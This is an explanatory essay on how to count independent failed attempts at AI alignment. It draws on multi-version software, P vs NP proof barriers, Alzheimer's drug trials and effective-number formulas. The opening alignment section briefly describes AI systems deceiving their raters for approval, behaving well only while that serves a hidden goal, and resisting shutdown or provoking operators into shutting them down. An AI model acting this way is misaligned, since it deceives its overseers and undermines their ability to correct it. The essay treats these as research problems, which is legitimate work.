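# How many independent attempts have been made at an alignment problem?

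## What a count of failed attempts can show

The alignment problem is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that behave according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Burden et al. (2023) describe it as "still open and unsolved" in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI. One difficulty is that developers train a system by rewarding it when people approve of its output, and a sufficiently capable system could get more approval by fooling those people than by helping them. Another is that a system with some unrelated goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal, and developers have no reliable way to tell it from a system that does the task as intended.

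Researchers usually break the problem into smaller ones, such as how to design an agent that lets its operators switch it off. Much of the early work modelled an AI as an expected-utility maximiser, which assigns a number (a utility) to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The designer then has to pick a utility for shutdown. If it is too low, the agent resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to provoke its operators into switching it off. According to an analysis by Soares and colleagues, summarised by Burden et al., balancing the utilities so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown gives it an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. A reader could count these designs as three failures, or as one because they differ only in a number.

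Some people argue that because many researchers have tried to solve alignment and all of them have failed, the problem is probably unsolvable or very hard. Dai (2019) raised a mild version of this argument in the comments under his essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He asked a critic, who writes as Shmi, whether it is useful evidence of intrinsic difficulty when every plausible approach people can think of looks hard. Shmi had first dismissed the essay as an "argument from lack of imagination", but agreed that such a record is an indicator, especially when the people who are stuck have already solved related problems. He gave the example of physicists who tried to quantise gravity in the 1950s and 1960s, after their successes with electromagnetism and the weak interaction, and had made very little progress half a century later. The forum post *The Control Problem* goes further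 and compares safe advanced AI to the perpetual motion machine, though it grants that flight and moon rockets also once seemed impossible.

A solvable problem would produce the same run of failures if everyone had made the same mistake. Yudkowsky (2022), in the otherwise very pessimistic *AGI Ruin*, gives an example from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a simple function. For decades most researchers used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. The ReLU, which replaced them, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and it works much better. A list of failed many-layered networks from the sigmoid years could have been long, but a large share of the failures would have had this one cause.

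Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, applies a related objection to a real case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its overseers correct it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calls this "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He argues that society has spent very little total effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. If a group would very likely fail whether or not a solution exists, its failure is weak evidence about whether one does. But Christiano also concedes to the pessimists that researchers in other fields often choose problems just out of reach, whereas people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody checked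 beforehand that it has a solution.

### Attempts, families and what counts as failure

An *attempt* is one proposal specific enough that someone could show whether it works. This excludes much of what people have written about alignment. For example, Yudkowsky suggested in Coherent Extrapolated Volition that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Burden et al. describe this as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, and it leaves open how much agreement among people it needs. Nobody can refute it until someone fills in such details.

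A *family* is a group of attempts that share a central idea and are vulnerable to the same objection. The three shutdown designs belong to one family.

A problem is *solvable* if some approach, tried or untried, would meet its stated requirements. These requirements vary a great deal between authors. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. *The Control Problem* is about whether any method could keep such systems safe over the long term, and a proposal could fail that test but pass Yudkowsky's. A problem can also be solvable without being solved in time. Yudkowsky expects failure on the first critical try, but he still considers the problem solvable, since he thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

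*Failure* here means that someone has shown that an attempt does not meet the stated requirements. This definition is narrow, and people who say that everything has failed often count three other kinds of attempt along with the refuted ones.

Some attempts are merely abandoned, because the researchers ran out of money or interest or met an obstacle they thought was fatal. Shmi gave Dai an example from physics, the Landau pole, which is a mathematical breakdown in theories of forces such as electromagnetism. Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of it. The approach still went on to produce quantum electrodynamics, the most precise theory in physics, although the inconsistency remains.

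Other attempts are untested. Eric Drexler proposed that developers build many AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, instead of one general agent. Burden et al. report the main objections, which are that many tasks do not split up neatly and that general agents would outcompete the services in the market. These objections are reasons to doubt that companies will follow the plan, but they do not show whether the services would be safe if companies did.

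Some attempts work in part, and not everyone agrees that all have failed. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. The article maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Both views can be true of the same technique if it controls present systems but nobody knows whether it would control much stronger ones.

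Refuting one attempt does not refute its whole research direction. Christiano complains that critics object to one implementation and then dismiss the approach, even though later researchers can choose other details. An objection rules out the whole direction only if it also applies to versions that nobody has written yet.

### Twelve papers, or one

In an invented case, twelve papers propose ways to make an agent accept shutdown, and critics have refuted all twelve. One author wrote six of the papers, all on the idea of penalising the agent for resisting, with a different penalty weight in each. A second author wrote four papers on two ideas, and a third wrote two papers on one idea. Every paper depends on the assumption that some agent that maximises expected utility will accept shutdown safely.

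| Unit | Failures | When this is the right count |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 12 | Each paper has a flaw of its own that leaves the other eleven standing |
| Idea | 4 | One objection defeats every paper on an idea and reaches no further |
| Author | 3 | Each author has a blind spot that spoiled all of his or her papers |
| Assumption | 1 | No expected-utility maximiser accepts shutdown safely, so all twelve fail together |

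Choosing between these rows requires knowing why the papers failed, which the list of titles does not show. If the assumption is false, that one discovery explains all the failures, and it does not affect designs that do without expected utility. Such designs are at least conceivable. Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously maximise any utility function, so human-level intelligence does not require it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends that researchers who analyse the limitations of a safety proposal consider which other proposals share them. This matters more as the number of proposals grows. One alignment contest drew 197, which might be 197 independent tests or far fewer.

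Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty with theories. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) study what follows when scientists search hard for a rival to a theory and find none, so they need rules for when two theories are distinct. Their first rule is that theories count as one if they make exactly the same predictions. Their second is that theories also count as one if they differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, because changing a parameter is much easier than inventing a new mechanism. Under the second rule, the six penalty papers count as one attempt.

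Beyond that, they let the scientists concerned decide what counts as a single proposal, and scientists may define it quite broadly. From the 1980s, particle physicists argued that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data. Their claim was about the principle, and they had little trust in any specific model of it. Similarly, "no expected-utility maximiser will do" is a narrower claim than "no AI design will do", and twelve refuted papers from within one formalism are much stronger evidence for the narrower claim than for the broader one. Leaving this decision to the experts is less comfortable in alignment, though, because researchers who disagree about whether the problem is solvable will probably also disagree about which proposals are really different.

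### Why unrelated attempts still fail together

Even attempts with no author, idea or assumption in common do not give statistically independent results, because they all face the same problem. The model by Dawid and colleagues has one variable for the number of theories that exist to be found and another for difficulty, which covers the complexity of the problem and the cleverness and resources of the people working on it. A search is more likely to fail when there is less to find and when the search is harder, so failure supports both explanations. Dawid and colleagues warn that it may support "too complicated for our current science" more strongly than the conclusion the scientists were hoping for. Which explanation gains more depends on the probabilities one starts with.

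Dawid and colleagues' original proof assumes that a problem's difficulty and its number of alternative solutions are independent. This is doubtful for alignment, where a problem with very few solutions may well also be complicated. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general result without that assumption. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept that a theory can gain support from something other than its own empirical evidence. The objection has less force against the inference about alignment. Dawid and colleagues infer a shortage of alternatives from a failed search, and then infer the adequacy of a theory from that shortage. The alignment argument uses only the first inference, which is as ordinary as concluding that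 keys are not in a room after a long search of it.

A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard, so it raises the estimated chance that the next attempt will fail, even if the two teams have never heard of each other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a solvable problem is equally likely to be moderately hard, so that any one attempt has a 50% chance of failing, or very hard, so that the chance is 95%. Before anyone tries, the overall chance that a given attempt fails is 72.5%. After one attempt fails, the probability that the problem is very hard rises to about 66%, and the chance that the next attempt fails rises to about 79%.

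The same effect is familiar from jury theorems, mathematical results about how often a group of voters reaches the correct verdict. The earliest, which Condorcet published in 1785, treats the voters' judgments as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can fail to be independent in this sense even when no voter influences another. Jurors hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room, and any of these can lead several of them to the same error. The dependence disappears once these common causes are held fixed, but only if the jurors do not sway each other directly. Given everything the jurors share, one juror's mistake then does not make another's more or less likely.

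For failed attempts the corresponding idea is *conditional independence*. It holds if, once one supposes the problem solvable and of a given difficulty, learning that one attempt failed does not change the probability that another fails. In the example, if the problem is known to be very hard, the second attempt has a 95% chance of failure both before and after the first one fails. (If the problem is unsolvable every attempt fails anyway, so only the solvable case needs checking.)

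Two attempts that rest on the same assumption may not be independent. If the problem is still solvable and moderately hard, but the shared assumption has a 30% chance of being false and both attempts are certain to fail if it is, the first attempt fails with probability 65%. Once it has failed, the second fails with probability 73%. The probability rises because the first failure makes it more likely that the assumption is false, even though nobody has learned anything about solvability or difficulty. The second failure is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable or very hard than it would have been without the shared assumption.

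How much to hold fixed is partly a matter of choice. The lecture slides *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* recommend fixing all the common causes of people's votes, not just the correct answer. That argues for fixing a problem's difficulty as well as its solvability. But fixing the truth of the shared assumption too would go too far here, because the failures would then come out independent again, hiding the shared mistake that the analysis is meant to detect.

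### Missing failures and repeated ones

This reasoning assumes a complete list of attempts, but only the ones that somebody wrote up are available. A researcher who thinks of a scheme and soon sees its flaw has little reason to publish either, so the real number of failures is larger than the published number. How much this matters depends on how different the unpublished attempts were from the published ones. If a hundred people privately tried the same obvious idea, they add at most one family of attempts, whereas a few failed attempts at something far from the published approaches would be more informative than most published failures.

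Repetition distorts the list in the other direction, by making it longer. Once an author has a formalism and a set of working proofs, changing one condition takes little work and yields another paper. Christiano remarks that people in the field gravitate to the most tractable research, which would also fill the record with approaches that have convenient tools. Refutations are uneven too. Showing that a proposal fails takes effort, and critics tend to spend it on widely discussed proposals, leaving obscure ones untested.

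There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Suppose that, in the invented case, two other researchers tried a design without expected utility, found a fatal flaw and told nobody. Counting twelve papers would then overstate the variety of what people tried, while counting one assumption would understate it.

Anyone interpreting a list of failed proposals has to estimate how many separate tests it contains, after allowing for overlap and for attempts the list leaves out. They also have to decide how far that many failures should lower confidence that the problem is solvable.

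## Three ways in which separate teams come to fail together

Software engineering, mathematics and medicine each have a well-documented case of many people working separately on one problem and failing together. The causes differ, and so does how much each failure should count as evidence.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes ask several teams to write the same program, then run all the versions and take the majority answer. This is called N-version programming. It helps only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, taking the majority answer is no more reliable than running one program.

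In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference books. Each program then had to pass an entry test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program so that the test would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of an additional program that had already gone through several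 million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But Knight and Leveson found 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates reported for each, there would have been about 127 such inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
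|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 126 | 551 |
| 3 | about 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 or more | about 0.001 | 361 |

In some pairs of programs, one program shared almost all of its failures with the other. One of the Irvine programs failed on 97 inputs and one of the Virginia programs on 2,297. They had 94 failures in common, when by chance they would probably have had none.

Part of the explanation is that people made the same mistakes. The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, meaning that the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. But a shared mistake did not always produce shared failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at the program's limited precision. This caused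 between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate teams should be expected to fail together. Take all the programmers who might be given a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

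P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts only the first term on the right. The two predictions agree if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence predicts.

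The difference is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of inputs are easy and one program in a thousand fails on each, while the other 1% are very hard and half of all programs fail on each. A random program then fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 36 inputs in a million, but the formula gives about 2,500. Once one program has failed on an input, the other has a 42% chance of failing on it too. The first failure makes it likely that the input is very hard, just as one failed attempt at a problem makes it more likely that the problem is very hard.

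A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, with the average program failing on 2 inputs in 10,000, and asked how many versions a majority vote needs to keep its failure rate below one in a billion. The formula that assumes independence gives five, and theirs gives seventeen. Adding versions can even do harm, because on an input that more than half of all programmers get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer.

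Knight and Leveson's experiment drew heavy criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and from his former students. Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process", and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. One of the students, Mark Joseph, thought that 200 inputs were far too few for an acceptance test. The critics also cited a UCLA experiment in which the developers of six versions removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them.

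Knight and Leveson answered these points about five years after their first results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The students had tested their own work before submitting it, so the 200 inputs were an additional check. Counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a vote compares outputs, and many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. The UCLA researchers had not tested for independence, but a NASA-led group had, using 20 programs that teams at four universities wrote by a method close to the one the critics recommended. That group also rejected independence, and its members included John Kelly, one of the critics.

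On the narrow question of independence, the reply is convincing. The critics' objection to the scale of the experiment is stronger, since students wrote the versions, which averaged 554 lines. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one program they studied. Using separate versions still reduced failures, but by much less than independence would have. A vote among three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 7 in 10,000 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

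Separating the teams further does not easily bring the rest of the benefit. The joint failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. In a follow-up study of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such failures. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with many programs written from one specification.

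On two of the million inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed and the other nineteen succeeded. An observer who knew how reliable the programmers usually were, and heard only that eight of them had separately got the same input wrong, would probably have concluded that no program could handle it. The observer could have discovered this error by looking at the other programs and inputs. With an unsolved problem, the only input is the problem itself, and nobody has a correct answer for comparison.

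### A class of methods that cannot work

A more careful programmer could have avoided any of those mistakes. But in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, mathematicians have proved that some methods cannot solve a famous problem no matter how well anyone applies them.

The problem is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Researchers have worked on the question for more than fifty years, and most expect that the two classes differ, but there is no accepted proof. *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* (2016), which contains an unverified proof of its own, lists three possible reasons. The claim may be false, it may be impossible to prove from the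 standard axioms of mathematics, or it may be provable by a technique that nobody has found, and a list of failed proofs is consistent with all three.

Researchers do have an explanation of why their existing techniques fail. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) names three results that explain this, which mathematicians call barriers. Each applies to techniques that had earlier produced important theorems in the same field, so their success on related problems was a poor guide to whether they would work on this one.

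Baker, Gill and Solovay found the first barrier, relativisation, in 1975. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. A proof relativises if it stays valid when every computer in it is given the same oracle. Proofs by diagonalisation usually relativise. They simulate the machines in a list one after another to construct a problem on which each machine gives at least one wrong answer. The simulation still works if both the machines and the simulator can consult the oracle.

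Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed two oracles. The first is so powerful that guessing a solution gives no advantage, and with it P equals NP. The second hides information that a machine can find quickly by a lucky guess but not by a systematic search, and with it P and NP differ. A relativising proof that P and NP differ would have to remain valid with the first oracle, where its conclusion is false. A relativising proof that they are equal would fail with the second for the same reason. So no relativising proof can settle the question.

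The natural proofs barrier, which Razborov and Rudich published in 1997, concerns attempts to show that some NP problem requires very large circuits, which would prove that P and NP differ. (A circuit is a network of logic gates that computes a function of inputs of a fixed length.) Researchers had obtained such results for restricted types of circuit by finding a property that no function with small circuits of that type has. In each case, a computer could test for the property efficiently, given the complete table of a function's values, and a sizeable share of all functions had it.

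This is a problem because cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits can't be told from random ones by any efficient test. A property that excluded every function with small circuits, and had the two common features, would provide such a test, because the cryptographers' functions would all lack it and a sizeable share of random functions would have it. Such a property could therefore exist only if the cryptographers were wrong. The barrier depends on this unproved assumption, but the assumption also implies that P and NP differ, because a fast method for NP problems would break the cryptography. So if the assumption is true, the theorem is true, but no natural proof of it can succeed.

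A technique called arithmetisation had meanwhile got around relativisation. It replaces a logical formula with a polynomial, which can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 (false) and 1 (true). It was used to prove IP = PSPACE, a theorem about what a checker with little time can verify by questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. *On P vs. NP, Geometric Complexity Theory, and the Flip I* (2007) explains that the proof does not seem to relativise, mainly because it is built on an explicit polynomial. In 2008, however, Aaronson and Wigderson identified the algebrisation barrier by extending the oracle argument so that machines can also query a polynomial version of the oracle. Proofs by arithmetisation generally remain valid under this change, but the answer to P versus NP still depends on the oracle.

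A barrier rules out only the methods it covers, and does not show whether a proof exists. Researchers proved IP = PSPACE, for example, after the first barrier was found and in spite of it. The 2007 paper also describes a long programme, geometric complexity theory, whose methods should avoid both relativisation and natural proofs. Researchers now routinely check new ideas against the list of barriers. *The Pattern Basis Approach to Circuit Complexity* (2016), for example, states with fair confidence that its approach would not relativise, but admits that its author understands algebrisation too little to judge.

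Passing the check does not guarantee success, and people can apply the check incorrectly. *Diagonalization Without Relativization* (2026), an unverified proof that P and NP differ, claims to evade all three barriers. It argues that algebrisation does not apply because the proof does not use arithmetisation. That reason is not enough, because the barrier covers every proof that would still hold if polynomial oracles were added, whatever technique it uses.

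The barriers are not fully separate either. Algebrisation generalises relativisation, so any proof that relativises runs into both. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) argues that all three share one structural property, though it states that this is not a formal derivation of the barriers. The list is still growing, as *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) indicates.

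Attempts to settle P versus NP with relativising proofs were certain to fail whether or not a proof exists, so even taken together, their failures are no evidence about whether the question can be settled. Someone who counted teams in 1974 would have taken each failure as a further test. They would also have had no reason to prefer a non-relativising method, although the failure of such a method would have been more informative than ten more failures of relativising ones. The theorems classify techniques rather than papers, however, so somebody has to read each proof to sort a real list of failures.

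### Many drugs, one hypothesis

Drug companies compete with each other and test different molecules on different groups of patients, but many of them may be relying on the same idea. The amyloid hypothesis, which Hardy and Higgins set out in 1992, has dominated research on Alzheimer's disease since the 1990s. According to this hypothesis, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain and leads to the other damage and the dementia. If so, a drug that removes amyloid or stops the body from producing it should slow the disease.

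Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, collected the mid-stage and late-stage Alzheimer's trials that were completed or stopped between January 2010 and May 2026. Of the 497 he could classify by mechanism, 153 (31%) targeted amyloid, and nearly all of these failed to show that patients benefited. Eleven of the twelve largest trials, each with at least 1,300 participants, targeted amyloid, and sponsors ended ten of the twelve for futility or lack of efficacy. Guth is the sole author and has a strong thesis, that grant panels, regulatory precedent and sunk costs kept companies pursuing a failing approach. His classification of trials is easier to check than his account of motives, since the trials come from a public register.

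Guth also repeats a well-known failure rate of 99.6%, based on one approval among 244 compounds tested from 2002 to 2012. He describes these as drugs meant to change the course of the disease. But according to *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, the only Alzheimer's drug to win US approval in those years was memantine, in 2003, and memantine treats symptoms. The figure therefore covers more than attempts to stop the disease, and certainly more than attempts to target amyloid.

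The amyloid drugs failed in different ways. *Unraveling the Gordian knot* lists three antibodies that failed in late-stage trials: bapineuzumab (Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer), solanezumab (Eli Lilly) and crenezumab (Roche). It also covers three drugs that block BACE, an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid-beta. One of these failed for lack of efficacy, and the other two raised serious concerns about toxicity. Toxicity is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a safer drug might still work. The worrying failures were the drugs that removed amyloid from patients' brains without slowing their decline, because they are direct evidence against the idea all the projects shared, at least for patients who already have symptoms.

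In January 2020, *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease* reported that many companies had tried to clear amyloid "but without success", and suggested that the amyloid hypothesis might not be completely feasible. Regulators have since approved two more antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, which clear amyloid and modestly slow decline in selected early-stage patients. Neither stops or reverses the disease.

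Experts disagree about how much this achievement is worth. A 2024 position paper from the Brazilian Academy of Neurology, *Use of anti-amyloid therapies for Alzheimer's disease in Brazil*, calls passive immunotherapy, the use of ready-made antibodies, the most successful approach so far to modifying the disease. It also reports that critics blame the disappointing results on causes ranging from trial design to the hypothesis itself. Guth considers the benefit dubious. He cites a 2025 analysis in which Lanctôt and colleagues used published thresholds for the smallest change on a standard dementia scale that would matter to patients. They found that in mild Alzheimer's dementia, even a drug that completely halted the disease would not meet those thresholds. But this is a strange argument against the antibodies, because a test that a complete halt would fail cannot distinguish a weak drug from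 an excellent one.

Evidence also suggests that the trials shared another assumption, about timing. In 2025, a study of people with inherited Alzheimer's gave the first indication that removing amyloid before symptoms begin may delay dementia. It used an antibody that had failed in patients who already had symptoms. Guth also finds that drugs with quite different targets, such as inflammation and metabolism, failed almost as uniformly as the amyloid drugs, even where tests confirmed that the drug had reached its target. He suspects that the trials treated people too late or measured the wrong outcomes. If he is right, sorting the trials by hypothesis would still overstate the number of separate tests.

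Investors who want to fund many such projects at once have a practical reason to estimate this overlap. If each project takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success, running them one after another means waiting 200 years on average for the first success. In *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics*, therefore, Lo, Ho and colleagues (2013) studied a portfolio of 49 projects that would run at the same time. They wanted a model in which "success or failure in one program has predictive power" for the others.

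In their model, every project has a hidden score, drawn from a standard bell curve, and succeeds if the score exceeds a threshold. For a 5% chance of success, the threshold is about 1.64. Two projects are correlated if their scores are correlated. There are too few successful drugs to measure these correlations, so scientists who knew the field rated each pair of projects as low, medium or high. The modellers converted these ratings to correlations of 10%, 40% and 80%, with 25% for a rating between low and medium. The modellers averaged two sets of ratings.

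Judgments about pairs of projects may contradict each other. If projects A and B have a correlation of 80%, and so do B and C, then A and C cannot have a correlation of only 10%. Lo and colleagues corrected for this by using a computer to find the closest set of correlations that is mathematically possible, though the corrected numbers are still based on opinion.

Small differences in these opinions matter a great deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 49 projects has a 5% chance of success and that every pair has the same correlation. The chance that all 49 fail is then 8% if they are independent, about 45% if the correlation is 40%, and about 76% if it is 80%, although each drug's own chance of working is the same in all three cases. (These are correlations between the hidden scores, and those between the outcomes are lower.) In UC Santa Barbara's *A Cure for Alzheimer’s Requires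 a Parallel Team Effort*, co-author Kenneth Kosik called for more basic research to "decrease the correlation among projects" as well as to improve each one's chances.

By 2020, most trials of amyloid drugs had tested only whether removing amyloid helps people who are already ill, so it would have been a mistake to count each company's failure as separate evidence that no drug can slow Alzheimer's disease. It would also have been wrong to treat them all as one failure and expect the next antibody to fail, because an amyloid drug, unlike a relativising proof, was not certain to fail. Differences between the drugs and the patients mattered enough for two of the drugs to win approval.

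## Formulas that turn overlap into an effective number

The *effective number* of a set of failed attempts is the number of fully distinct attempts that would have the same variety as the overlapping set. Statisticians, ecologists and machine-learning researchers have each developed formulas for it. For n attempts, these formulas give n if the attempts have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. Between those extremes, they can give very different numbers for the same attempts.

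### Average correlation

The simplest formula needs only the number of attempts and the average correlation ρ between pairs of them:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 50 attempts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6.

The formula comes from the study of averages. Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity, and each one's error has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the forecasts has an error variance of σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is larger because the error the forecasters share does not cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise. Survey statisticians call 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect, Leslie Kish's term, and use it to calculate the precision a survey loses by interviewing people in clusters. If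 interviewers question 20 people in each village, and neighbours' answers have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 513 independent ones.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how such dependence affects the value of expert advice and found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 5; ten attempts have an effective number of 3.6, and forty more add only about 1.1. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes.

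Correlations between real experts are often much higher than 0.2. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the thirteen worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. But these are correlations between forecasts, while Clemen and Winkler's model uses correlations between errors. Forecasts can correlate because they are accurate, even if their errors don't, so the figure of 1.6 is probably too low.

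The main difficulty with failed attempts is estimating ρ, because a correlation between outcomes can be calculated only if the outcomes vary, and they don't when every attempt failed. The estimate has to come from another source, such as expert ratings like those Lo and colleagues collected for Alzheimer's drugs, or a comparison of the attempts' assumptions. Small errors in ρ matter. Fifty attempts have an effective number of 8.5 if ρ is 0.1 and 3.2 if it is 0.3, and probably no one can judge the overlap between alignment proposals finely enough to tell these values apart.

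The limit of 1/ρ is also not fixed, because it assumes that new attempts will be as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. Suppose people have made ten identical attempts on each of five unrelated ideas. The average correlation is about 0.18 and the effective number is 5. Ten attempts on a sixth unrelated idea would lower the average correlation to about 0.15 and raise the effective number to 6. Broomell and Budescu report a similar result by Hogarth, who found that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation is better than simply adding the most accurate ones.

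### Family shares

Anyone who can sort the attempts into families can do without correlations. If p is the share of all attempts that belongs to a given family, then

effective number = 1 / Σp²

where Σ means adding up over all the families. The sum Σp² is the chance that two attempts picked at random belong to the same family, if the same attempt can be picked twice.

In the invented case of twelve papers on shutdown, suppose the second author wrote two papers on each of her two ideas. The four ideas then have six, two, two and two papers, so their shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The squares of these shares add up to 1/3, so the effective number is 3.

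A common alternative uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain one would be about the family of a randomly chosen attempt. The entropy is −Σp ln p, and the effective number is e raised to that power, or about 3.5 for the twelve papers. Both results and the plain count of four ideas are examples of what ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to small families. The plain count suits someone who thinks two papers tested an idea as thoroughly as six would have.

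Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies don't measure diversity until they are converted into effective numbers. For example, the probability that two random attempts come from different families is 0.90 with ten equally sized families and 0.99 with a hundred. The number of families has grown tenfold, but the probability has risen by only a tenth. The effective number rises from 10 to 100.

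An effective number based on family shares can fall when more failures are added to the list. If the first author publishes six more papers on the same penalty idea, the number drops from 3 to about 2.1. That is reasonable for measuring how evenly researchers spread their effort, but not for measuring how much they have tested, because new failures don't undo the earlier ones. The average-correlation formula has the same flaw, since duplicates raise the average correlation, but the plain count of ideas does not.

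The other weakness is that two attempts are counted as either belonging to the same family or having nothing in common. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold criticize the usual measures in ecology for the same reason, because they treat six species of barnacle as being as diverse as six dramatically different species.

### Pairwise similarity

Leinster and Cobbold's solution is to give every pair of species a similarity score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The scores form a table, Z, with one row and one column for each species. For attempts that all count equally, one version of their measure is

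effective number = n² / ΣZ

where ΣZ is the sum of every entry in the table. Each pair appears twice, and each attempt also has a similarity of 1 with itself. The result is the reciprocal of the average similarity.

For the twelve papers, suppose that two papers on the same idea score 0.9, and two papers by the second author on different ideas score 0.5. All other pairs score 0.3, because they still share the assumption that some expected-utility maximiser will accept shutdown safely. The entries add up to 74.8, so the effective number is 144 / 74.8, or about 1.9. If the 0.3 for the shared assumption were 0, the effective number would be 3.0. That one score therefore lowers the effective number by over a third, although it is invented here and would be somebody's judgment in a real case.

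This formula includes the other two. If Z is a table of correlations, the n entries on its diagonal are all 1 and the other n(n − 1) entries have an average of ρ. The sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ, so

n² / (n + n(n − 1)ρ) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the average-correlation formula. It doesn't matter whether the individual correlations are equal, since only their average enters the sum. And if Z is 1 for two attempts in the same family and 0 for any other pair, the formula becomes 1/Σp².

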